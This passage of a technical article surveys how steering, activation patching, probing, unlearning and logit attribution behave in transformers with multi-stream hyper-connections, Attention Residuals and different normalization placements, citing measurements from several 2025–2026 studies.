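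Each module applies its own mixing matrix, so a signal passing through the network is multiplied by one matrix after another. If each of 86 matrices enlarged the signal by 5 percent, it would grow about 66-fold. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on open-weight models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that training with unconstrained hyper-connections frequently became numerically unstable. DeepSeek adopted a remedy called manifold-constrained hyper-connections, which an earlier paper, *mHC*, had introduced. They require the mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, which means that no entry is negative and every row and column sums to 1. To get such a matrix, the model makes all entries positive, then alternately rescales the rows and columns until both sets of sums are close to 1. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so mixing cannot amplify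 a signal no matter how many layers there are.

### What later layers receive from an injected vector

The same constraint has a consequence for steering. Suppose a researcher adds a vector $v$ to stream $i$ alone. With $e_i$ for the column that has a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere, the state becomes $X + e_iv^{T}$. To add up the streams, multiply from the left by a row of ones, $\mathbf{1}^{T}$. Since every column of $H_{res}$ sums to 1, $\mathbf{1}^{T}H_{res} = \mathbf{1}^{T}$, and so

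$$\mathbf{1}^{T}H_{res}\,(X + e_iv^{T}) = \mathbf{1}^{T}X + v^{T}.$$

After any number of mixing steps, the sum of the streams still contains exactly $v$. This holds even if $v$ changes the mixing weights, because the changed matrix is also doubly stochastic. The modules' responses to $v$ are added to the sum, as they are in a single stream.

However, a module reads $H_{pre}X$ rather than the sum, so it receives each stream's share of $v$ multiplied by that stream's read weight. The table shows an example with two streams and a mixing matrix that keeps 80 percent of each stream in place and moves 20 percent to the other. It tracks $v$ through two mixing steps, leaving out the modules' responses, and gives the amount that reaches a module with read weights of 0.9 and 0.1, or of 0.1 and 0.9.

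| Where $v$ is added | Shares after one step | Shares after two steps | Received with weights 0.9, 0.1 | Received with weights 0.1, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stream 1 | 0.80, 0.20 | 0.68, 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Stream 2 | 0.20, 0.80 | 0.32, 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Half in each | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The shares always sum to 1, but the module may receive nearly twice as much of $v$ when $v$ is added to one stream as when it is added to the other. Without mixing, the ratio would be nine to one. Adding $v$ at full strength to every stream is the closest counterpart to ordinary steering. Because the rows of $H_{res}$ also sum to 1, mixing then leaves $v$ unchanged in each stream, and every module receives $v$ times the sum of its read weights.

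The injected vector $v$ can also weaken even when mixing conserves its sum across the streams. If mixing spreads $v$ evenly over four streams, each holds a quarter of it, and the length of the change across all four together falls by half. At the end, DeepSeek V4 combines the four streams into one using a learned output head, whose weights may give the injected vector more or less influence than an equal average would.

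*oHC* (2026) instead mixes the streams with rotation matrices, which preserve the length of the change but not its sum. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns shares of 1 and 0 into about 0.71 each, which sum to about 1.41.

### Released models with several streams

DeepSeek V4-Pro, V4-Flash and the later V4.1-Flash all have four streams, according to Raschka, who documents the architectures of released models. Unlike the other two, V4.1-Flash computes the read weights for each module one module earlier. A steering vector added just before a module therefore cannot change how that module reads the streams, although it can change how the module writes and how the next one reads.

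Two other developers have kept the streams and dropped the learned mixing. *Gated Residuals* (Raschka) describes Qwen3.8-Flash-Next as having four streams with learned read and write steps but no separate mixing matrix. Tencent's Hy4-preview fixes the mixing matrix to the identity, so each stream carries its contents forward (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026, *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*). In both models, a vector injected into one stream stays there in full and can reach the other streams only through what the modules write.

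### Removing streams and putting them back

Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model with four streams to find out whether the streams can stand in for each other. They first ran the model normally, storing every stream's state and all the mixing weights. They then set two streams to zero at one layer, keeping the stored weights, and measured the damage as the KL divergence between the normal and the damaged predictions, which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Finally they restored one of the two streams. If $D$ is the divergence, stream $i$ the restored one and stream $j$ the one still missing, then

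$$\text{Recovery} = 1 - \frac{D(j\ \text{missing})}{D(i\ \text{and}\ j\ \text{missing})}.$$

The table gives the recovery for each pair of streams in percent, averaged over layers.

| Pair removed | Recovery when the first is restored | Recovery when the second is restored |
|---|---|---|
| Streams 0 and 1 | 84.40 | 58.69 |
| Streams 0 and 2 | 80.61 | 74.78 |
| Streams 0 and 3 | 71.14 | 66.45 |
| Streams 1 and 2 | 58.47 | 81.10 |
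| Streams 1 and 3 | 66.56 | 82.42 |
| Streams 2 and 3 | 72.80 | 71.51 |

When streams 1 and 3 are both removed, restoring stream 3 repairs 82.42 percent of the damage, and restoring stream 1 repairs 66.56 percent. In all three pairs that include stream 1, restoring it repairs less damage than restoring the other stream. When streams 0 and 2 are both removed, restoring either one repairs most of the damage, and Peng and colleagues conclude that these two are redundant.

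The asymmetry is better supported than the redundancy. For small disturbances, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the disturbance. If two streams each supplied a different half of a signal, restoring one would halve the disturbance and remove three quarters of the divergence. Two non-redundant streams could therefore produce recoveries close to the 75 and 81 percent observed. Zeroing a stream is a large disturbance, so this calculation is only a guide, but it shows that a high recovery doesn't establish that one stream can replace another.

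Peng and colleagues also used activation patching, copying one stream at a time from a run on a slightly different prompt. Streams 0 and 2 affected the prediction more than streams 1 and 3, and stream 2 kept its effect into the middle layers. The researchers could not trace facts as Meng and colleagues had, because the model could supply the answer to only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts. They instead measured shifts in the whole distribution over next tokens, which show that a stream matters to the prediction but not where the model stores or retrieves a fact.

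### One dominant stream, or several in turn

The streams start as identical copies, and nothing in the update distinguishes one from another. In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied what happens to this symmetry during training. They trained four-stream models with 120 and 360 million parameters, mostly using mHC-lite, a variant that builds doubly stochastic matrices without repeated rescaling. In their main model, one stream soon supplied most of what the modules read and received most of what they wrote. Its norm also grew much larger than those of the other streams in the deeper layers.

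From layer 4 onward, most interpretable features also belonged to the dominant stream. Alimaskina and colleagues found this by training a sparse crosscoder, which describes all four streams with one shared set of features, and assigning each feature to the stream where it had the largest weight. They suggest that the imbalance comes from a feedback loop, in which a stream with a small early lead receives more updates, grows, and so contributes more to later inputs. Using learned factors to scale the copies slightly differently at the start reduced the imbalance and improved the models' predictions. With 16 streams instead of four, usage was more even but still far from uniform.

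Zhao and colleagues found a different pattern in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a much larger model with 284 billion parameters and 43 layers. They measured how widely each of its 86 attention and feed-forward modules spreads its weights across streams, using the effective number of streams, $1/\sum_i p_i^2$, where $p_i$ is stream $i$'s share of the weight. This number is 1 when one stream has all the weight and 4 when all streams have equal shares. It averaged 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

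The streams that modules read from most heavily changed with depth. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 modules in layers 0 to 21, while stream 2 or 3 had the largest at 36 of the 42 modules in layers 22 to 42. At 38 percent of modules, the stream with the largest read weight was not the one with the largest write weight. The streams also held different contents, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.4 between them after the first layer.

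Mixing was concentrated in the first half of the model. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the mixing matrices with the identity, perplexity rose by 41 percent for layers 0 to 21 but only 1.9 percent for layers 22 to 42. The early matrices hardly needed to vary from token to token, since fixing each at its average raised perplexity by only 0.2 percent. In principle, researchers could therefore estimate in advance how an early injection spreads across the streams. *Spectral-Sphere-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) also found mixing matrices close to the identity in models trained with three versions of the constraint.

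The small and large models also differ in amount of training data and exact design, so the cause of the different patterns is unknown. In a third study, *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, Oldenburg, de Kam and colleagues (2026) found little sign of any dominant stream. They added streams to OLMo-2 1B, an already trained single-stream model, and trained only the new connection weights. When they disabled one stream at a time on tasks such as subject–verb agreement and naming capitals, the stream that mattered most depended on the prompt.

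This result provides little evidence about models trained with several streams from the start, because the original weights of OLMo-2 had developed around a single stream and stayed frozen. In most of their versions, Oldenburg and colleagues also initialized successive modules to read different streams in rotation, so every stream had a role before training started. This starting point may explain much of the result, since Alimaskina and colleagues found that even a slight initial difference between streams reduces dominance.

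### Where to probe, patch and steer

If one stream dominates, methods for the standard design should carry over most easily. Researchers can find the stream from its read and write weights, then probe, patch and steer it as if it were the only one. The main danger is picking a stream the model hardly uses. Steering would then fail, or seem to need extreme strength, even with a good vector.

In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, researchers have to choose which vector to probe or steer at each depth. A probe on stream 0 in layer 30 might well find information, since the streams hold different contents, but most modules at that depth give more weight to stream 2 or 3. The researcher could then wrongly conclude that the model was using that information. Probing the combined vector $H_{pre}X$ avoids this, because that vector is the module's input. It is a poor place to steer, however, because a vector added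 there enters only one module and never joins the streams, so it affects later layers only through that module's output.

Streams 2 and 3 are the natural first choice for steering in the second half of this model, because the streams barely mix there and a vector stays in the stream it is added to. For patching, it makes sense to copy all four streams first, to test whether a position matters, and then one at a time, to see which stream carries the effect. If patching a single stream has no effect, that may only mean that another stream carries the same information. Where the important stream depends on the prompt, as in the fine-tuned OLMo-2, the stream would have to be chosen for each task, and adding the vector to every stream is safer. These suggestions follow from the update rule and the measured weights, but they still need testing with steering vectors.

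*mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks*, a LessWrong post, compares an mHC model, an mHC-lite model and a single-stream model trained with otherwise matching settings. The logit lens gave sensible predictions in both multi-stream models. On one example, three of the mHC model's four streams agreed on the top token at the last layer, while the mHC-lite streams predicted different tokens, including "sofa", "floor" and "end". The mHC model reached 90 percent of its final accuracy by layer 22, compared with layer 31 in the single-stream model and layer 35 in the mHC-lite model.

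The same comparison found that the usual attention pattern no longer identified previous-token heads in the mHC models. These heads pass each token information about the one before it, and they normally show up as a diagonal stripe in a plot of attention weights. In the mHC models, they had to be found by removing heads and measuring the effect. The comparison used only one model of each kind, so these differences could be partly due to chance.

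### Streams trained for different objectives

If developers could give each stream a known role, they would not have to discover afterwards which one matters. Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, tried this with ModernBERT, an encoder that turns text into vectors for search rather than generating text. One training objective rewarded matching a query and a document by their words, the other by their meaning. In the specialized models, each objective used its own half of the streams at the output, while in the control models both objectives used all the streams.

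With four streams, specialization raised the average ranking score over 13 search benchmarks from 0.441 to 0.453, a gain several times the variation between training seeds. The gain was just as large when the researchers retrained the models with every mixing matrix fixed to the identity, so it came from the read and write weights.

The streams separated only near the output. Through most of the network, the specialized and control models behaved alike. In the final layers, streams with different objectives had a cosine similarity of about 0.26, while those with the same objective stayed at about 0.99. Agarwal and colleagues also found that linear CKA, the similarity measure used in *Ablate and Rescue*, stayed close to 1 even where cosine similarity showed the separation, so high CKA between streams is weak evidence that they hold the same information.

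This design offers a labelled place to read or steer, but little isolation. In the last layers, the feed-forward modules read mostly from the word-matching streams and wrote mostly to the meaning-matching ones, so changing a word-matching stream can also affect the meaning-matching ones. The shared computation in the earlier layers would be another obstacle for a developer who hoped to store a dangerous ability in one stream and delete it later. The study did not try deleting or editing a stream, and its two objectives were closely related.

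### Attention Residuals

Attention Residuals change the path through depth in another way. Instead of adding every output to a running sum, the model stores the outputs of earlier modules and lets each later module take a weighted average of them. *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the full form, in which the input to module $l$ is

$$a_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1}\alpha_{l,i}\,\delta_i, \qquad \alpha_{l,i} = \frac{\exp\!\big(q_l^{T}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\delta_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{l-1}\exp\!\big(q_l^{T}\,\mathrm{RMSNorm}(\delta_j)\big)}.$$

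Here $\delta_0$ is the embedding, $\delta_i$ is the output of module $i$, and $q_l$ is a learned vector that module $l$ uses for every token. A block version saves memory by summing the outputs within each group of modules and attending to the group totals.

The Chinese company Moonshot announced that Kimi K3, its 2.8-trillion-parameter model, uses Attention Residuals (Kimi, 2026). It released the weights on July 27, 2026 (Raschka, 2026, *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*). *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes another model with the block version, in which each group contains eight modules, or four transformer layers.

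The effect of an injected vector now depends on where it is added. A vector added to $a_l$ affects later modules only through module $l$'s output. A vector added to a stored output $\delta_i$ stays available to every later module, each of which applies its own weight to it. Each module's weights over the earlier outputs sum to 1, but the weights on a particular output across later modules have no fixed sum, so there is no equivalent of the conserved sum in mHC.

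The injected vector can also change its own weight. Suppose a module gives three earlier outputs scores of 1, 0 and 0, which the softmax turns into weights of 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. If adding $v$ to the first output raises its score to 2, the weights become 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. The module then receives more of $v$ than it would have at the original weight, and about half as much of the other two outputs. The effect of steering could therefore be strongly nonlinear in the steering strength.

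The design may also make some interventions easier. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) points out that a standard stream keeps an early layer's output only as part of a sum, whereas Attention Residuals keep each output separately addressable. A researcher could read off how much layer 30 draws on layer 3, or set that one weight to zero without changing the other connections. In the block version, this works only for whole groups. The logit lens, however, has no running stream to read. The nearest substitute is $a_l$, but each module forms it with its own learned vector, so applying the unembedding matrix to it may not give meaningful predictions.

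### Depth-weighted steering on ordinary models

*Depth-Aware Activation Steering via Attention Residuals* (Shilong Zhao, 2026) borrows the idea for steering but doesn't change the connections between layers. The method takes a vector for a personality such as "concise", computes a softmax weight for each layer from the middle upward, and divides the vector among those layers in proportion to their weights. Zhao tested it on Qwen3-0.6B, which uses standard attention, and Qwen3.5-0.8B, which uses linear attention in most layers. Neither model has Attention Residuals.

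Compared with adding the whole vector at one middle layer, dividing it across several layers shortened the answers by a further 18.6 characters on average, from roughly 180. Three internal measures of the target concept also rose slightly. But the main comparison used untrained depth weights, and there was no comparison with an even spread. The result therefore shows an advantage for spreading a vector over several layers, but not that the attention-style weighting contributed to it.

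Some of the internal gain may be simple arithmetic, because dividing the vector puts part of it closer to the layer where the final measurements are made. Shilong Zhao found that the added vector accounted for the whole rise in one such measure at the injection layer. The target was also fairly unspecific, since vectors for other personalities kept 94 to 99 percent of the effect. In Qwen3-0.6B, single-layer steering did not shorten answers significantly. Training the depth weights raised alignment with the vector at the last layer from 0.027 to 0.283 on new prompts, but the training had optimized that alignment, and the main comparison did not include the trained weights.

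### Interventions that remain untested

As of early December 2026, steering, knowledge editing and unlearning appear to be untested in language models with hyper-connections or Attention Residuals. Probing has been partly tested in multi-stream models, using the logit lens, crosscoders and similarity measures, but the LessWrong comparison still lists linear probes as future work. Activation patching and stream removal have been tested directly, though mainly in small models.

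Editing methods would need changes beyond the choice of layers. In an mHC model, a feed-forward module produces one output vector and writes a multiple of it to each stream. A ROME edit changes that vector, so it can't change the streams independently. MEMIT divides a desired change in a single stream among several layers, and would need a new target that covers all the streams and accounts for the write weights. With Attention Residuals, each layer's share of the edit would reach later modules with a different weight.

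Unlearning has a related difficulty. The streams share the attention and feed-forward weights, and only the small sets of connection weights belong to particular streams. Deleting a stream therefore removes a route through the model but leaves nearly all of the model's trained weights in place, so further training might make the removed knowledge accessible again.

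## Where normalization sits, and what happens when it is removed

In most transformers, a module reads a rescaled copy of the residual stream, so it responds to the direction of the state and hardly at all to its length. The effect of adding a vector therefore depends on the state's existing length. The placement of normalization determines how long states become, and researchers have also tested models without normalization.

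### The formulas and the three placements

The two common kinds are LayerNorm and RMSNorm. For a state $h$ with $d$ coordinates, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, give formulas that, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, amount to

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h) = \gamma\odot\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta, \qquad \mathrm{RMSNorm}(h) = \gamma\odot\frac{h}{r(h)}, \qquad r(h)=\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\textstyle\sum_i h_i^2}.$$

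Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the state's coordinates, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and bias, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. Both versions bring every vector to length $\sqrt d$ before they apply $\gamma$. RMSNorm skips the subtraction of the mean, which reduces computation with little loss of quality. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) lists Llama, Mistral, Gemma, Qwen and DeepSeek among the families that use it. Doubling $h$ also doubles $r(h)$, so the input to the next module doesn't change.

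With $F$ for an attention or feed-forward module and $N$ for a normalization, the three placements are:

| Placement | Update | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-norm | $x' = x + F(N(x))$ | GPT-2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 |
| Post-norm | $x' = N(x + F(x))$ | BERT, RoBERTa, ELECTRA |
| Sandwich norm | $x' = x + N(F(N(x)))$ | Gemma 2, Gemma 4 |

The original transformer of 2017 used post-norm. Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, explain that later designers moved to pre-norm because gradients flow through it more stably. Post-norm remains in text encoders related to BERT. Some recent papers use "post-norm" differently, to mean normalizing a module's output before it joins the stream. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) does so for Gemma 2, Gemma 4, OLMo 2 and Olmo 3.1. In such models, removing a direction from a module's output matrix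 does not fully remove it from what the module adds to the stream, because the learned scale $\gamma$ then stretches the coordinates unevenly.

### Why the stream grows, and what this does to a steering vector

In a pre-norm model, nothing rescales the residual stream before the final normalization. If a state starts at length $a$ and ten modules each add a vector of length $a$ in perpendicular directions, it ends at length $a\sqrt{11}$, or about $3.3a$. Each new write is then a smaller part of the total, so training may favor longer writes in later layers. *Angular Steering* (Vu and Nguyen, 2025) describes the growth in length across layers as exponential. *Selective Steering* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) reports a less regular pattern for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the models measured in *Angular Steering*, with rapid growth in the early layers, a stable middle and a steep rise near the output.

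Post-norm resets the stream's length after every module, which shrinks earlier contributions. If each write is as long as the stream and perpendicular to it, every normalization multiplies the older content by $1/\sqrt2$. After ten modules, an early vector makes up about 3 percent of the state's length, compared with 30 percent in the pre-norm example. The direct path from an early layer to the output is therefore much weaker. Sandwich norm keeps the additive stream but gives each module's output a standard size, adjusted by $\gamma$, so large internal values alone can't make a module write an unusually long vector.

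Growth matters for steering because the next module reads only the direction of the state. Suppose a steering vector has length 25 and is perpendicular to the state. It turns the state by the angle

$$\theta = \arctan\frac{\lVert v\rVert}{\lVert h\rVert}.$$

For a state of length 50 the angle is about 27 degrees, and for a state of length 500 it is about 3 degrees. After normalization, the vector makes up 0.45 of the shorter state's length but only 0.05 of the longer one's, so the same vector is nine times weaker in the longer state. The angle also grows more slowly as the vector gets longer. In the shorter state, a vector of length 50 gives 45 degrees and one of length 100 gives 63, and no perpendicular vector can reach 90. Using one fixed coefficient across layers therefore compares interventions of very different strength, which is why Wu and colleagues scaled theirs to the model's activations.

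### Relative strength and rotation

One remedy is to set the steering strength as a fraction of the activation's norm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues, 2026) does this separately for each token. With a fraction of one half, a steering vector perpendicular to the activation turns it by about 27 degrees, whatever its norm.

Real steering vectors are not exactly perpendicular to the states they change, so equal fractions can still produce different angles. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, include a method that chooses the strength for each token so that the steered state reaches a set cosine $t$ with the steering direction. For a state of length $r$ whose cosine is now $c$, the required strength works out as

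$$\alpha = r\left(\frac{t\sqrt{1-c^2}}{\sqrt{1-t^2}} - c\right).$$

The required vector length is proportional to the state's length $r$. If the vector and state start out perpendicular, reaching a cosine of 0.5 takes a vector of length 29 for a state of length 50, and one of length 289 for a state of length 500.

Rotation changes an activation's direction in the same way but keeps its original length. Vu and Nguyen's method, Angular Steering, rotates the part of the activation that lies in the plane defined by the behaviour's direction and a second axis. Once the next module has normalized the state, adding a vector amounts to a rotation of less than 180 degrees, and projecting a direction out amounts to a rotation to 90 degrees from that direction, while Angular Steering allows any angle. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized copies of the state. Each copy feeds only one module, so they repeat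 the rotation after every input normalization in the network.

Dang and Ngo argue that the fast implementation of this method fails to preserve length, but the formula they analyse does preserve it. The formula replaces the part of the state inside the plane with another vector of equal length in the same plane. Unlike an ordinary rotation, it sends all states to the same final angle, which erases the differences in angle between them. Their alternative turns every state by the same amount, and acts only in layers where the two sets of training examples lie on opposite sides of zero along the chosen direction.

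The length of an activation seems to carry little information that steering should protect. Aparin and Gaintseva trained probes for truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity on seven models. Probes on activations scaled to unit length did about as well as probes on raw activations, while probes given only the length stayed near chance. But increasing the length during steering sometimes worked better than keeping it fixed. At a high target cosine of 0.7, making the steered state 20 percent longer gave lower perplexity than the three shorter settings in every test split, with little change in the concept itself. Across their tests, modest increases in length cut perplexity by a factor of up to 1.8.

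They suggest that a longer state leaves more room for other information. In a pre-norm model, the effect has a simpler description. Normalization removes any change in length alone before the next module reads the state, so multiplying the state by 1.2 has the same effect as dividing everything that later layers write by 1.2. Later additions then change the steered direction, and whatever else the state held, slightly less.

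Rotation has also done badly in at least one comparison. On a benchmark that asks a model to express basic emotions, scored from 0 to 100, Xenos and colleagues compared Angular Steering with adding the plain difference of averages:

| Model | Unsteered | Angular Steering | Plain addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.5 | 18.1 | 58.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.7 | 22.3 | 61.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 23.2 | 27.2 | 78.9 |

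They were promoting their own method and counted only settings that kept fluency and relevance above 85 percent, which penalizes a method that disrupts text early. Still, rotation and addition produce the same direction when they aim at the same cosine for each token, so restoring the length is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The choice of plane and the rotation at every layer are more likely causes.

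### When activation sizes vary within a layer

A fixed steering strength at one layer works well if all states there have similar lengths. In *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026) measured the length of the state at the last token of each prompt in four models. After they divided each length by the layer's average, the standard deviation was only 2.5 to 7.3 percent of the mean. Adding a vector that is perpendicular to the states and half their average length would turn a state by about 28 degrees if it is 5 percent shorter than average, and by about 25 degrees if it is 5 percent longer.

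Aparin and Gaintseva found that this regularity depends on the model. State lengths varied fairly little in the middle and later layers of Llama and Qwen, but much more through most of Gemma's network. The same vector would turn a state half the average length by 45 degrees, and one 50 percent longer than average by 18 degrees. A coefficient tuned on average behaviour could therefore disrupt Gemma on some prompts and barely affect it on others. Aparin and Gaintseva suspect that normalizing module outputs causes the variation, but they tested four Llama models, two Qwen models and only one Gemma model, Gemma-2-9B, so the cause remains open.

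Even in Llama and Qwen, the last token is a good place to measure, because massive activations often occur at the first token. These are a few coordinates that are hundreds or thousands of times larger than a typical one and nearly the same for every input. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) describes how they occur together with attention sinks. An attention head's weights must sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to attend to puts its weight on a token with little content, usually the first one.

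Pre-norm allows activations of such sizes because the next module normalizes them. Their size still affects training, because the gradient that passes back through a normalization is proportional to $1/r(h)$. McClendon and colleagues tested this relation by removing large coordinates one at a time, and the product of gradient and size stayed nearly constant. They also found that overall activation size depends on weight decay, the training setting that pulls weights toward zero. Typical activations kept growing when they switched weight decay off near the peak, but shrank when it stayed on. Two models with the same normalization may therefore need different steering strengths if they were trained with different weight decay.

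Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, observed that the first token's vector in GPT-2 Medium grows from a length of about 500 to 3,600 at a single attention layer, close to ten times the length at other positions. Suppose a prompt has 20 tokens, and the first has a vector of length 3,600 while the others have length 400. The average length is 560. Adding a steering vector half as long as this average turns an ordinary token's vector by 35 degrees instead of the intended 27, and the first token's by less than 5. If the strength is instead set separately for each token, the first token receives a steering vector of length 1,800. Many heads attend to this token, known as the attention sink, so the change may affect every later position. Leaving out the first token and using the median length avoids both problems when the sink is at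 the first position, but it can also be elsewhere. Checking a fixed set of coordinates isn't a reliable way to find it either, because the coordinates that grow large can differ between training runs. In three runs of Pythia-410M that differed only in random seed, the three largest coordinates had none in common.

### Unlearning that depends on activation size

Representation Misdirection for Unlearning, or RMU, trains a model so that its internal states on unwanted material move toward a meaningless target. Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, give its loss, which in the notation used here is

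$$\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_f}\big\lVert h_\ell(x) - c\,u\big\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_r}\big\lVert h_\ell(x)-h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(x)\big\rVert^2.$$

The vector $u$ has a fixed random direction and length 1, and $c$ sets the target's length. The second term keeps states on the retain set close to those of the original model. Unlike ordinary steering, RMU changes the weights, but only in layer $\ell$ and the two layers below it.

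With $c$ fixed at 6.5, RMU worked on the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr at layers 3 to 10 but not at layers 11 to 31. In the early layers, states on the forget set were shorter than 6.5 and grew toward that length during training. In the later layers, they were already longer than 6.5 and stayed that way, and the loss did not converge. Pre-norm growth probably explains the difference. To lengthen a state, the trained layers only have to add a large vector, but to shorten it they have to cancel what all the layers below have added.

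Dang and colleagues replaced $c$ with $\beta\lVert h_\ell^{\text{frozen}}(x)\rVert$, a multiple of the original state's length, and used $\beta = 5$ for their reported results. This version, Adaptive RMU, worked at most layers. At layers 11 to 31 it lowered average accuracy by a further 15.6 percent on questions about hazardous biology and by 9.6 percent on questions about cyberattacks. At layer 7, where the original also works, the comparison is closer:

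| Zephyr-7B | Biology (%) | Cyber (%) | General knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

The first two columns should fall toward 25, the score for guessing among four answers, and the third should stay high. Adaptive RMU caused more forgetting at this layer but also lowered general knowledge by another 1.8 points, so some of its advantage may come from a stronger intervention. At the later layers, it fixes a real fault in the original RMU.

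In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the same research group later used a different target, made by adding a random vector of fixed length to the original state. This never requires a state to shrink, but the fixed length again changes the direction of long states less than that of short ones. RMU and Adaptive RMU are still used as baselines, for example in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026). Dang and colleagues tested Zephyr, Yi, Llama 3 and Mistral, none of which normalizes module outputs. If forget-set states in Gemma vary in length as much as the states Aparin and Gaintseva measured across prompts, a fixed $c$ would be too small for some examples and large enough for others in the same layer. In mixture-of-experts models, changing the states can also change which experts run.

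### Why normalization prevents exact attribution

The final state is a sum of component outputs, so without the final normalization, each logit could be split exactly among the components. Normalization prevents this because it divides the state by a number that depends on all the components together. Direct logit attribution, the usual workaround, keeps this divisor at its value from the original run. To measure a component's direct effect, researchers instead subtract its output from the final state, normalize again, and record the change in the logit.

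A two-coordinate example shows the difference. Suppose component A writes $(3,0)$, component B writes $(0,4)$, and the token's logit is the sum of the two coordinates after RMSNorm with $\gamma = 1$. The full state $(3,4)$ has RMS $r = 3.54$, so the logit is $7/3.54 = 1.98$.

| Component | Attribution with fixed divisor | Logit after removal | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
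| B | 1.13 | 1.41 | 0.57 |
| Sum | 1.98 | | 1.13 |

The attributions add up to the logit and rank B above A, even though removing either one has exactly the same effect. The direct effects correctly measure what removal does, but they do not add up to the logit. The shift in the divisor after a removal also explains part of self-repair, although *Conditional Co-Ablation* found that known backup heads in GPT-2 Small kept about four fifths of their extra response when the divisors were held fixed.

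In a real model, one head is a much smaller part of the state than A or B. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) argues that the final rescaling is nearly the same for all heads at a given step, so it distorts the size of their scores but not their ranking. The error in size can be large. Across GPT-2 Small's attention heads, Baroni and colleagues found that attribution and direct effect differed on average by 49 percent of the average direct effect, with a 95 percent interval from 30 to 66.

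One solution is to include the normalization in the calculation. *IG-Lens* (2026) accumulates each layer's effect in small steps along a path through the normalization and the softmax. Its layer scores add up exactly to the change in the token's probability. A more drastic solution is to remove the normalization from the model.

### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Baroni and colleagues removed LayerNorm from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced the standard deviation $\sigma$ in each LayerNorm with a constant, its average over many tokens. This leaves a linear operation that can be merged into the neighbouring weight matrices. Replacing every LayerNorm at once ruined the model, so they replaced them one at a time and trained briefly after each replacement to let the loss recover. They began with the inputs to the feed-forward parts, continued with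 the inputs to attention and finished with the final normalization. An extra loss term discouraged differences in $\sigma$ between token positions. The procedure took 300 to 800 training steps and 0.3 to 1 percent as much data as the original training.

Kanavalau and colleagues followed with a simpler schedule, in which a single setting gradually shifts each normalization to be removed from its normal operation to a fixed linear one. The table compares the final losses on web text. The control models received further training but kept LayerNorm.

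| Model | Control | All removed, one at a time | All but the last removed gradually | All removed gradually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 3.013 | 3.080 | 3.058 | 3.069 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.755 | 2.772 |
| GPT-2 Large | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.628 | 2.623 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.514 | 2.531 |

For GPT-2 XL, removing the normalizations one at a time raised the loss by 0.025, or about 2.6 percent higher perplexity, and training for longer did not close the gap. On the Pile, a more varied collection of text, a very small number of sequences raised this model's mean loss to 130, while its median loss was 1.09, compared with 1.01 for the original GPT-2 XL. The gradual method avoided these failures and had a mean loss of 2.65 after removing every normalization.

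Removing LayerNorm made direct logit attribution exact, as the algebra implies, but did not improve attribution patching on 480 name-completion prompts. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the results of many activation patches at once, and researchers had blamed LayerNorm for much of its error. The main errors probably come from attention and the feed-forward layers instead.

Removing LayerNorm disabled some of the model's own mechanisms. Confidence neurons, which sit in the last feed-forward layer, write mostly in directions that hardly affect the relative scores of tokens. They lengthen the final state, so LayerNorm divides by a larger number, all logits shrink and the probabilities become more even. This can't happen when a constant replaces LayerNorm's divisor. In GPT-2 Medium, replacing the activity of the three strongest confidence neurons with its average raised the original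 model's loss but had no effect on the version without LayerNorm. That version was also overconfident, and the average entropy of its predictions fell from 2.86 to 2.53. The first token's vector was no longer unusually long, though 45 percent of heads still treated the token as an attention sink, compared with 55 percent before.

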